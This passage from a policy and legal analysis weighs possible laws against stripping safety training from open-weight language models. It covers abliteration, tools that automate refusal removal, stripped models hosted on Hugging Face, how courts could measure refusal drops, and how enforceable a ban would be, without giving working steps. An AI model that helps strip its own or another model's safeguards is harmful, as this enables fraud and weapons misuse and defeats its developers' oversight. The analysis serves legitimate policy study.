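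This offence applies to a tool even if nobody has yet used it to make an illegal image. It also covers adapting a tool, so it can apply to someone who modifies a lawful generator. But it depends on why the person made or adapted the tool, and removing a general safety filter may not by itself show the required purpose. The Act separately lets the government authorise testers to check whether AI systems can produce such images. It has no equivalent offence for language models that explain how to make weapons.

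### China's rule on AI labels

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025, prohibit people from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the required labels. They also prohibit supplying tools or services that help others do so. These rules are a closer model for a ban on stripping safety training than California's marking law, because they apply to anyone and cover both the act and the tools. The word "maliciously" also means that people who remove a label by accident are not covered.

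But the rule protects only the labels on content, so a person could strip a language model's refusals and still comply by labelling everything it produced. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services require companies that serve the public to keep illegal content out of their systems' output, so offering a stripped model as a public service in China would probably break them. The duties in those rules fall on the service provider, and organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public are exempt.

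### What the licences allow

Licences for open-weight models differ greatly on whether users may strip safety training. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people alter and redistribute the work, and neither mentions safety training. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. Apache requires people who distribute modified files to state that they changed them, but someone who labels a model "uncensored" is already disclosing the change. By choosing these licences, DeepSeek and OpenAI gave up most of their power to use copyright against people who strip safety training.

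Restrictive licences can forbid stripping safety training. Since Llama 3.2, Meta's acceptable use policy has prohibited users from intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. Google's prohibited use policy for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 bars attempts to override or circumvent safety filters. It is less clear whether "safety filters" includes refusals trained into the weights.

The 2025 version of Nvidia's Open Model License automatically ended a user's rights if they bypassed a safety guardrail, or made it less effective, without putting in a substantially similar one suited to their purpose. A company could therefore replace a guardrail that refused too many harmless requests, but could not just remove it. The distinction is sensible, although users might disagree with Nvidia about which replacements were suitable.

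Normally, only the developer that issued the licence can enforce it. The developer can end the user's permission, ask a model hub to remove the stripped copy, or sue. The police cannot arrest someone for breaking a licence, and a fraud victim usually cannot sue under a contract between the developer and the fraudster. A developer may see little benefit in pursuing thousands of hobbyists, many of them anonymous or abroad, who have paid it nothing and may be promoting its model.

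A lawsuit would also raise the unsettled question of whether copyright protects a model's weights. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that a person who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright, but that case concerned code written by people. American copyright requires a human author, and a computer sets a model's weights during training, so a court might decide that they are not protected. The developer would then have to rely mainly on contract law, which generally binds only those who agreed to the terms. Someone who downloaded a stripped copy from a stranger might never have done so. Copy-protection law might offer the developer another claim, but it was not written to address model refusals.

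## What exactly would a ban forbid?

No existing law makes it an offence to strip a language model's safety training, so a legislature that wanted a ban would have to decide which acts to forbid, which refusals and models to protect, and what the offender must have known or intended. Depending on those choices, the offence could apply to only a few large suppliers or to everyone who has downloaded a stripped model.

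### Which acts

A ban only on stripping would miss most people who use stripped models, because they downloaded the model or pay for access to it. It would also miss people who repackage and publish models that others have stripped. Banning possession as well would cover anyone with a copy, even one forgotten on an old hard drive, but not customers who only pay for access.

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has an example of each approach. Section 72, on generators of child sexual abuse images, includes possession in the offence, though ministers had not brought it into force by July 2026. Section 99, in force since 29 June, covers generators of fake intimate images and leaves out possession. A ban on possession is easiest to defend when the thing has no lawful use, as with a generator made for child abuse images, but stripped language models have many lawful uses.

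Publishing stripped models spreads them more than possessing them does. In the 2025 count, models published by 20 accounts received 85.8% of the downloads, so making it an offence to publish them could affect most of the supply while applying to few people.

If lawmakers also want to forbid selling access, they need to say so. A customer of a hosted service sends questions and gets answers but never receives the model, so the provider could argue that it has supplied nothing. Both British offences avoid this argument by defining a "thing" to include a program, electronic information and a service. They also excuse a host that didn't know what a user had uploaded, if it promptly removes the file once it knows. Model hubs would need a similar rule, because they can't test every model they host.

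Tools are harder to regulate. A program that automates abliteration can strip future models as well as current ones, so it may matter more than any single stripped model. But researchers need the same program to test whether a new defence works.

The law would also have to define what counts as altering a model. A person can suppress refusals while a model is running without changing its weights, so an offence that covered only weights would be easy to avoid. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, use a much broader definition that includes changes to a model's weights, to the software around it and even to its prompts. In a criminal statute, that definition could make a cleverly worded question an offence, but they chose it to describe a whole industry, and they discuss how regulators could narrow it. Lawmakers could cover changes to the weights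 and to the model's internal activity, and exclude the prompts a user types.

### Which refusals and which models

A ban on removing any refusal would protect much more than refusals about weapons. Some models decline to write violent fiction, and some avoid subjects that a government censors. Researchers' safety tests can be just as broad. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) used a published set of 440 unsafe requests, some of which ask for medical, legal or financial advice. A model that a hospital had trained to give medical advice could do badly on this test because it would answer the medical requests.

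Lawmakers could instead protect only the safeguards against the gravest harms. California's vetoed SB 1047 listed such harms, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The list included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included damage on that scale by a model acting autonomously, if the same act by a human would be a serious or violent felony. The last item, "other grave harms" of comparable severity, is too vague for a criminal offence. The list also describes harms after they have occurred, whereas a law against stripping would have to describe the help a model might give beforehand.

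A law limited to grave harms could still cover people who have no interest in causing them. Refusals on different subjects depend largely on the same small part of a model's internal activity, so abliteration tends to remove them together. A hobbyist who only wants a model to write murder scenes may also remove its refusals about nerve agents. To exclude the hobbyist, the law would have to consider intent.

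A ban could use a capability threshold to exempt people who alter weak models. According to Williams and colleagues, a good criterion should track risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not cover too many people. The computing power used to train the original model is fairly easy to measure. A threshold as high as the FRONTIER Act's would probably exempt most models stripped of safety training.

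But computing power is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. In *distillation*, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with far less computing power. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg would normally treat the smaller model as if it had passed the same threshold as the larger one.

Counting only the computing power used for the *modification* would be worse, since stripping safety training needs so little. The European Commission's one-third threshold has this problem. Hacker and Holweg would keep it but add "consequence scanning", a structured check for major new risks. An organisation that fine-tuned a model on hate speech could then be subject to a provider's duties, however little computing power it used. This is a sensible way to assign regulatory duties, but it suits criminal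 law less well, because people need to know in advance what is a crime and few hobbyists could carry out a reliable risk analysis.

### What the person knew or intended

Under *strict liability*, prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant knew or intended anything. A strict-liability offence would cover people who accidentally weaken a model's refusals through ordinary fine-tuning.

Requiring knowledge would protect those people only until they tested the model. A hospital could be guilty if it found the damage and kept using the model, but not if it never checked, so the law would give hospitals a reason not to test. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* deals with wilful ignorance by making people accused of possession or supply prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what they had. This would be harsh on ordinary engineers. Researchers have warned since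 2023 that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a prosecutor could argue that anyone who fine-tunes a model has cause to suspect that its refusals are weaker.

A ban that depends on intent must also specify which intent it means. A hobbyist who abliterates a model intends to remove its refusals but usually doesn't intend to help a criminal. An offence that requires only an intention to remove refusals would cover the hobbyist but not the hospital. An offence that requires an intention to enable a crime would cover neither, and would probably also exclude most people who make or sell stripped models.

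### Three model offences

Lawmakers could combine these elements in many ways. The three drafts below show the range, without any exemption for research. A *broad ban* would forbid any substantial removal:

> A person commits an offence if they alter a language model and it then refuses substantially fewer harmful requests than before. A person also commits an offence if they possess, publish, supply or sell access to such an altered model. The prosecution does not have to prove that the person knew about the change or intended it.

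A *distribution ban* would leave private stripping alone:

> A person commits an offence if they publish a language model, supply it to others or sell access to it, knowing that someone altered it to remove its refusals of harmful requests. A host that stores a user's upload commits the offence only if it learns that the model was altered this way and does not promptly remove it.

A *narrow ban* would require both a grave harm and criminal intent:

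> A person commits an offence if they remove a language model's safeguards against helping with mass-casualty weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, or supply a model after someone has removed them. The person must intend that they or someone else will use the model to commit a crime involving such weapons or attacks.

The table applies each draft to the same cases.

| Case | Broad ban | Distribution ban | Narrow ban |
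|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital fine-tunes a model for medical work and weakens its refusals by accident | Guilty if the drop is substantial | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| A security firm reduces over-refusal in a model for its own testers | Probably guilty | Not guilty unless it passes the model on | Not guilty |
| A hobbyist strips a small model at home to write fiction | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
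| A researcher publishes stripped weights | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| A company sells access to a stripped model | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty unless it intends a customer to commit such a crime |
| An engineer compresses a model to fit a laptop and weakens its refusals | Guilty if the drop is substantial | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| A developer releases a base model, or never adds safety training | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

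The broad ban applies to the hospital much as it does to the company selling access. Prosecutors would probably leave the hospital alone, but its lawyers could hardly rely on that.

In principle, the security firm removes only refusals of legitimate requests, and the law does not aim to protect those refusals. But a tester hired by a server's owner and a thief might type the same request to break into the server, which would be legitimate from the tester and harmful from the thief. A test made up of such requests would count the firm's improvement as a loss of safety. A possible exception could follow Nvidia's 2025 licence, which let users replace a guardrail with a similar one suited to their purpose.

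Compression means storing each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments by Kumar and colleagues suggesting that compressing a model to two bits per weight makes it less safe than compressing it to four or eight. The distribution ban does not apply to the engineer in the table, who does not want to remove refusals. It would apply to someone who knowingly compressed and republished a model that another person had stripped, as many accounts on Hugging Face do.

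The distribution ban separates these cases best, because it covers people who make stripped models available to strangers but not accidents or private use. But it would still let a criminal strip a model in private, and would prohibit a researcher from publishing one for other scientists to study.

On the facts given, nobody in the table would violate the narrow ban, though none of them is planning an attack. The ban would apply to someone acting alone who strips a model to plan an attack. In the United States, that person might not yet have committed conspiracy or an attempt, so the narrow ban could let police act earlier. It would do little to reduce the supply of stripped models.

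### A model with nothing to remove

The developer in the last row is the hardest case because all three drafts depend on someone having removed safety training. A base model, or one released without safety training, has none to remove, but it can be just as dangerous as a stripped model. GLM-5.2, as Z.ai released it, refused none of SaferAI's tasks. The broad ban would not apply to Z.ai or anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2, but a person who abliterated a much weaker, more cautious model could be prosecuted.

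People could also use this gap to avoid the ban, by training a published base model to follow instructions but not to refuse, without removing any safety training. A ban might even discourage safety training, since a developer that wanted to attract hobbyists could leave it out to spare them the legal risk.

Williams and colleagues mention a rule that would forbid fine-tuning models on material about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This would cover someone who adds dangerous knowledge without removing any refusals, but it would not help if the base model already had that knowledge.

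Lawmakers could close more of the gap by regulating what a model does, whatever its history. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) takes this approach in its ban on nudification apps and generators of child sexual abuse material. Companies may not market systems intended to produce such material, or systems that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible. The ban can therefore cover a system that never had safeguards. Users break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

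The regulation's preamble lists refusal training among the possible safeguards. But if the system's purpose is not to produce the forbidden output, the ban covers only output that the system can produce without "significant technical modification". It is unclear whether quickly stripping safety training counts as significant, since it takes little effort but can greatly change what the system does. If courts looked at effort, the developer of an open-weight image generator might have to answer for safeguards that anyone can remove in minutes. If they looked at the effect instead, the developer would probably not be responsible for what happened after someone stripped the model.

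A similar rule for language models would be difficult to write. A court can often recognise a forbidden image by looking at it, but whether an answer gives meaningful help with a weapon depends on its accuracy and on what the reader already knows. Even for images, Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* criticised the draft bans for not explaining what would make a safeguard effective, and argued that developers should describe their safeguards in enough detail for outsiders to test them.

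Under the final text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Even state-of-the-art refusals are easy to strip from open-weight language models, so a developer might comply by adding refusals that users can then remove. A strict version of the rule could also forbid releasing base models, which researchers can sometimes use instead of stripped ones. Such a law would mainly require developers to build in safeguards.

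### How a court could measure removal

Under the broad ban, a prosecutor would have to prove that refusals had fallen substantially. An expert could give the original and altered models the same harmful requests and compare how often they refused. If there are $n$ requests, and the models refuse a share $r_0$ before the change and $r_1$ after it, the drop and its approximate 95% margin of error are:

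$$(r_0 - r_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_0(1-r_0) + r_1(1-r_1)}{n}}$$

Suppose the expert uses 440 requests and refusals fall from 90% to 20%. The margin of error on that 70-point drop is about 5 points, so the drop is far too large to be chance. If refusals fall only from 90% to 86%, the margin of error is slightly larger than the drop, so there may have been no real change.

Deliberate stripping usually causes a very large drop in how often a model refuses unsafe instructions. Fraser and colleagues cite work by Lermen and Rogers-Smith in which models went from refusing all of them to refusing about 1%. A court could identify a model like that with some confidence. Accidental damage is often smaller and harder to judge.

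The formula accounts for chance in the choice of requests, but not for randomness in training and answering. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on ordinary questions and answers, repeating each run five times with the same data and settings but different random choices. Fine-tuning always made the models comply with substantially more unsafe requests. But after four passes through one dataset, copies of the same model complied with between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests. If a statute set the limit at 75%, two engineers who used the same model, data and settings could get different verdicts.

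A single answer is weak evidence too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that trying each request only once misclassified 7.6% of them. An average of 19.4% of requests switched between refusal and compliance at a setting that allows a lot of randomness, compared with 7.8% at the least random setting. If a prosecutor showed a jury one alarming answer, the defence could reply that the original model sometimes gives it as well. Experts would need to repeat every request several times on both the original and the modified model.

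Someone also has to decide what counts as a refusal. Fraser and colleagues used a language model as the judge. In earlier tests, its agreement with human judges was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one example, the model marked two answers to the same request for hate speech as compliance, although one was highly toxic and the other essentially harmless.

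Whether someone has broken the law can also depend on which version counts as the "before" model. Suppose three people alter a model in turn, each reducing its refusals by 20 percentage points. If the offence requires a drop of 50 points from the version each person received, none of them has committed it. If the court compares the result with the developer's release, the third person is held responsible for a 60-point drop after causing only 20 points of it. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the original so that testers can tell whether a harmful answer comes from it or from a later change. This is usually easy with an open-weight model because the original is public.

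The narrow ban would need a more specialised test. Experts would have to judge whether the altered model gives real help with a weapon, since a model that never learned the relevant science may comply but give wrong answers. The court would also have to keep the correct answers out of the public record.

A court could avoid some of these difficulties by judging the person's evident purpose. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied the thing for the forbidden use. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the creation of images without consent. For stripped models, the circumstances could include the model's name, training data and advertising. A company that advertises AI that "doesn't say no" would struggle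 to deny its purpose, while a hospital could point to its medical training data. If a supplier gave a stripped model a neutral name and didn't say how it was made, the court would have to rely on the refusal scores again.

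## Could a ban be enforced?

Before a court could judge anyone's purpose, authorities would have to find the stripped model and the person responsible. That is nearly impossible when people strip models at home, but fairly easy when a company sells access to a stripped model. A distribution ban could probably remove most stripped models from the large American websites, but it would do much less about foreign websites. Its value therefore depends on how many people would look for the models there.

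### People at home

Someone who strips a model's safety training on their own computer leaves almost nothing for an outsider to detect, because the model can run without an internet connection. A model hub may have a record of the download, but it would show only that the person obtained the original model, which would still be legal.

The police would mostly discover private stripping after seizing a computer for some other reason. An examiner could then compare the model on it with the developer's public release. Some people also reveal themselves in online posts. NPR reported that a user on a cybercrime forum wanted AI to make scam calls, and someone recommended a tool that automates abliteration. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Posts like these are useful leads, but the police would care far more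 about the fraud or the attack than about whether the model had been stripped.

A ban on private stripping would therefore mostly add a charge to cases already under way. It could still help prosecutors when the planned crime is hard to prove. But when many people break a law and the police can detect few of them, the choice of whom to charge becomes rather arbitrary.

### Tool authors and code sites

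People who write stripping tools are easier to find than people who use them, since a tool spreads by being public. Weidmann gives interviews under his own name. If a country banned such tools, its police could act against an author who lived there. To act against one abroad, they would need the help of another government, which might consider the tool legal. Other programmers could also maintain the tool without its author. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep his tool available in case platforms took down abliterated models.

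Code sites can remove a tool quickly, but at present they have little reason to. GitHub, the largest, forbids using the site to directly support attacks that cause damage. It allows "dual-use" security material, which helps both attackers and defenders, and assumes that people who post it mean well. If attackers abuse such material very widely, GitHub may restrict access, usually by requiring a login, and it removes material entirely only as a last resort. A stripping tool would probably stay up under this policy, because researchers use such tools to test defences. A statute naming these tools would change GitHub's position, but the source code is a small file that anyone can email or post elsewhere.

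### Model hubs

Hugging Face could detect many stripped models by searching for them, because their makers label them. A ban would make this harder, since uploaders could switch to neutral names. The site's existing security scans wouldn't help much. According to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, a partner company scans uploaded models for malicious code. These scans protect people who download the files, but they don't test which requests a model refuses.

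Hugging Face would have to test models to find stripped ones that aren't labelled. Giving 440 harmful requests to each of the more than 3 million models it hosts would produce over 1.3 billion answers to grade. But downloads of stripped models are concentrated in a few accounts, so the hub could instead focus on popular uploads and compare each with the public original.

Hugging Face's content policy already prohibits some of these models. Stokel-Walker reports that it bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The word "designed" may not cover a model that refuses nothing, since such a model can write malicious code without having been made for that purpose. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a copy published by the policy-monitoring service ConductAtlas, includes another clause, which ConductAtlas labels as a rule for Australian users. It says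 uploaders must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that their content could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Read literally, this clause is hard to reconcile with deliberately removing a model's refusals. The policy lets Hugging Face remove content and suspend or close accounts.

Enforcement has been uneven. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, the site still hosted the same uploader's other abliterated version of GLM-5.3, behind a page of conditions that users had to accept. It also still hosted other people's models marketed for attacks. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

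Hugging Face's record with sexual deepfakes is similar, even though its policy on them is much clearer. The policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent, as Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* noted. Hugging Face took down some of the image generators that journalists reported in 2025. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many others still available, and most of the uploaders Transformer had identified still seemed to have accounts. A legal duty with penalties would probably make removals more consistent than a policy the company can apply when it likes.

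Removing models from one hub can also just move them to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The uploads show how easily models can move, but not how many of Civitai's users followed them. An American statute would cover both sites, so users would have to move the models to a site abroad.

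In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the largest model hub, for $12.93 billion and promised that it would remain an open platform for models from every developer. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia could easily pay for testing and legal advice. But if the purchase goes through, a ban enforced through hubs would also give Nvidia, which publishes hundreds of its own models, a legal reason to decide which altered models the public may have.

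### Companies that run models

A ban would be easiest to enforce against a company that sells access to a stripped model, because the company has to advertise for customers and has an address and a bank account. The startup Abliteration, for example, runs its altered GLM-5.3 itself and sells access through a programming interface, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). Investigators could buy an account and test the model in an afternoon. If a court then ordered the company to stop, customers would lose access immediately, because the company doesn't let them download the model.

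A customer can rent a bare machine from a cloud company and run any model on it, and the company usually doesn't look at what is running. It knows who pays the bill, and it could answer a court order or close an account after a complaint. To find stripped models without a complaint, it would have to inspect its customers' private work, which banks and hospitals would not accept.

An American ban would be mostly unenforceable against foreign hosts. A court can order an American payment company to stop serving a foreign business that sells access, but that works less well against a site that gives models away. Internet providers could block the site, but users can get around blocks, and the United States has been reluctant to impose them. Foreign hosts would also have a reason to exist without a ban. China has blocked Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi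 Jinping* mentions, so developers there need other places to share models.

### Are the hubs enough?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks control over hubs and cloud companies would be enough to make a ban worthwhile. Writing in Tech Policy Press in August 2026, he proposed outlawing open-weight models that fail a government safety assessment. He was answering the AI reporter Tony Peng, who had argued that published weights are "shared globally in minutes", so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the models.

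MacCarthy compares the argument that a ban couldn't be enforced to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though some people will always break the law. He also argues that outlaws would not get the models easily. They would have to download the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers belonging to a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A banned model would survive only in criminal parts of the internet that ordinary companies and users don't visit.

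This is a good argument about the largest models, because most people who wanted to misuse one would need somebody else's hardware. But some small models run on a home computer, so the argument is weak for those. A ban on distribution also cannot recall the copies people already have.

The argument is also weaker when applied to stripping. Under MacCarthy's proposal, the original model would be illegal too, so someone who wanted to misuse it would have to find an illegal copy of a very large file. A ban on stripping would leave the original on Hugging Face, where anyone could download it legally and then strip its safety training at home.

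MacCarthy concedes that foreign hosts, AI companies and customers are the real gap in enforcement, and proposes to close it through cooperation, especially with China. The two countries already work together against child abuse networks and scam centres, and they had planned talks on AI safety for September 2026. Cooperation seems possible on models altered to help with biological weapons. A general agreement to protect models' refusals would be harder, because the governments would have to agree on what a model should refuse.

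### What copy-protection law did to DVD software

American copyright law has had a comparable ban since 1998. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. It also forbids them to make or supply a tool or service that is primarily designed for circumvention, has little other commercial purpose, or is marketed for that use. For measures that only limit copying, Congress banned the tools but not the act of circumvention. A ban on distributing stripped models would similarly target suppliers rather than users, and for the same reason, since suppliers are easier to find.

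The law's first big test involved DVDs, which film studios had encrypted so that only licensed players could show them. In 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, helped to release DeCSS, a small program that removed the encryption. The studios sued the hacker magazine *2600*, which had posted it. In 2000 a federal court in New York ordered the magazine to stop posting the program and to stop linking to other sites that had it. An appeals court rejected the magazine's free-speech objections and upheld the order the following year, but by then many other sites had copies, and protesters had printed the code on T-shirts. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003.

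The law worked better against companies. 321 Studios, an American business that sold DVD-copying software, closed in 2004 after courts ordered it to stop. RealNetworks withdrew a similar product and paid $4.5 million in 2010 to settle the studios' case. SlySoft, based in Antigua, lasted until 2016, and a successor in Belize then revived its product. Free decryption software stayed available throughout.

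So the law kept DVD copying out of mainstream American products, but copying still wasn't hard for anyone who searched for a free tool. Nobody knows how many people the law deterred. Some presumably never learned that copying was possible, because no shop sold the software.

A ban on tools that strip safety training would lead to disputes like the one GitHub faced under section 1201. In October 2020, GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, after the recording industry complained that the program circumvented copy protection. Programmers reposted copies in protest. GitHub restored the program within a month, after deciding that it didn't break the law.

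The comparison with DVDs fails in two ways. The studios were losing sales, so they had a reason to pay for years of lawsuits. Developers of open-weight models have little reason to sue people who strip them, so the government would have to enforce the ban. Studios can also tolerate some copying as long as most people keep buying films, whereas a law meant to prevent mass-casualty attacks might stop nearly everyone and still miss the one person who would carry one out. Fraud is more like film copying, since each scammer deterred reduces the total harm a little.

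### What happened with diesel pickups

The US Clean Air Act bans removing or disabling a vehicle's emission controls and selling parts whose main effect is to defeat them. As with stripping safety training, the owner alters their own property, often to improve its performance, and the harm falls on other people.

Many owners have ignored the law. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) draws on evidence from the agency's investigations of people and companies that sold or installed such parts. It estimates that owners removed the emission controls from at least 550,000 diesel pickups over about a decade. That is around 15% of the diesel trucks sold with such controls in that time, according to The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions*. Over their lifetimes, the altered trucks would emit more than 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides.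 According to Green Car Reports' *Illegal emissions tampering on diesel trucks is rampant*, the EPA compared their effect on air quality to adding more than 9 million unaltered pickups to the roads, or about 16 for each altered truck.

Many of the other 85% of owners probably never wanted to alter their trucks, and there is no estimate of how many would have done so if it had been legal, so the figure does not measure how many the law deterred. It does show that a ban can coexist with an open market in the banned product. Retailers advertised the parts online, and The Day reports that they often avoided penalties, partly because agencies like the EPA had limited resources.

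Enforcement then became much stricter for a while. The EPA made these parts a national enforcement priority and pursued the companies that manufactured and sold them. Carscoops reported $10 million in fines against a North Carolina shop. Some people went to prison, including Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who served seven months for conspiring to disable emission controls.

Most of the criminal enforcement has since ended. President Trump pardoned Lake in November 2025. In January 2026 the Justice Department told prosecutors to stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with the onboard systems that monitor emissions, and to drop existing cases, as Cowboy State Daily's *Department Of Justice Halts Federal Diesel 'Delete' Prosecutions* (2026) reported. CBS News reported that the decision rests on the theory that such tampering is only a civil offence under the Act. The department said it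 would still bring civil cases "when appropriate", according to E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'*. In March a court ended the probation of a convicted seller, Rudy's Performance Parts, and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines. The company's law firm, Sidley (2026), said nobody had opposed the request.

Congress didn't change the Clean Air Act during any of this. Enforcement of a ban on stripping safety training could also change while the law stayed the same, especially if its wording left room to argue about whether a violation was a crime. A company deciding whether to sell access to stripped models would have to guess how the next administration would treat it. That uncertainty weakens deterrence, but it also makes it risky to rely on lax enforcement.

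In other ways, trucks are easier to regulate than models. A truck has a registration number and an owner, and some states inspect its emissions. Each altered truck needs its own part and often a mechanic, so the EPA could estimate tampering from sales records. One person can strip a model and give copies to a million people at almost no cost, without keeping any records. The law also requires truck makers to fit emission controls, whereas safety training is optional. Every altered truck pollutes, while most stripped models may never hurt anyone, so the harm from trucks is easier to measure and a blanket ban on tampering with them is easier to justify.

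### How many misusers would friction stop?

Both precedents suggest that a ban would make stripped models harder to get, but not unavailable. That could still prevent some misuse, because not everyone who would misuse a stripped model would go to the trouble of making or finding one.

Suppose $N$ people would misuse a stripped model from an American hub or provider if it were legal. After a distribution ban, a share $s$ of them strip a model themselves. Of the rest, a share $f$ get one from a foreign host or an illegal copy. The ban stops whoever remains:

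$$\text{people stopped} = N \times (1 - s) \times (1 - f)$$

All the numbers in the table are invented, with $N$ set at 1,000.

| Invented scenario | Strip a model themselves ($s$) | Share of the rest who use a foreign host or illegal copy ($f$) | People stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 20% | 50% | 400 |
| Few can strip a model | 5% | 50% | 475 |
| Many can strip a model | 40% | 50% | 300 |
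| Foreign hosts are hard to find | 20% | 10% | 720 |
| Foreign hosts are easy to find | 20% | 95% | 40 |

Foreign hosts matter most in these examples. Changing the share who can strip a model moves the result between 300 and 475, while changing the share who go abroad moves it between 40 and 720, because the table gives the second share a wider range. That seems reasonable. Stripping a model takes some patience and suitable hardware, so the share who would do it probably isn't close to 100% yet. Downloading a file from a foreign site takes almost no skill, so nearly everyone might do it if a search engine listed the site, but few might if the site were hard to find or they didn't trust the file. If automated tools became so simple that 90% of misusers stripped their own models, however, the ban could stop at most 100 people even with no foreign hosts.

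The formula also assumes that a person without a stripped model gives up. Some would use a lawful model that rarely refuses, or lie to an ordinary one about being a researcher. If half of the 400 people in the middle case succeeded this way, the ban would prevent only 200 from getting the help they wanted.

Counting people can also exaggerate how much harm a ban prevents, because the most dangerous misusers are likely to be the most determined. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 would each do one unit of harm and 50 skilled criminals would each do 50, for a total of 3,450 units. If the ban stops 400 of the first group and none of the second, it stops 40% of the people but prevents only about 12% of the harm. It would prevent a larger share if much of the danger came from impulsive or isolated people whom an agreeable model encourages, since they may be the least likely to persist.

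Lawful users would face the same obstacles and have more reason to obey the ban. If 100,000 people used stripped models for fiction, research or security work and 80% of them complied, the ban would stop 80,000 lawful users and, in the middle case, 400 misusers, or 200 lawful users for every misuser stopped.

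## Would a ban restrict speech or protect censorship?

People who use stripped models lawfully could challenge an American ban in court, arguing that it unconstitutionally restricts speech. They could also raise the political objection that safety training reflects a company's opinion of what people should read, which the state should not enforce. The constitutional argument is very strong when the ban is applied to a research paper, but much weaker when it is applied to a file of weights. The political objection is strong against a law that protects every refusal a developer trains into a model. A law that protected only refusals about a few grave harms would avoid most of this objection, but it would be harder to defend as neutral about speech.

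### When code counts as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and posting the software online usually counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, who had devised an encryption method as a doctoral student, wanted to publish it in a paper and as *source code*, the form of a program that people write and read. Another program translates source code into *object code*, the ones and zeros that a machine runs.

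*Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, 1999), a 2–1 appeals court decision, held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It also held that the export licensing scheme was a *prior restraint*, meaning that people needed official permission before they could speak. The scheme was unlawful because officials had almost unlimited discretion, some decisions had no deadline, and rejected applicants could not go to court. The opinion expressed no view on object code. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it that September so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government settled first. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts still cite it.

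Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on a website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But what the code does still affects how far the government may restrict it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules on encryption code were valid, noting that the government must show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rules would reduce them.

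The closest precedent for a ban on stripping is the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), which upheld an order against *2600* magazine over the DVD program DeCSS. The judges agreed that code can be speech, and they included object code because some programmers can read it. But they distinguished a program, which can produce its result at a click, from a recipe, which achieves nothing until a person understands it, decides to follow it and acts. In their view, Congress had regulated only what DeCSS did, not what it might communicate to a reader. They compared this to a ban on selling skeleton keys, which would still be valid if some of the keys had slogans on them.

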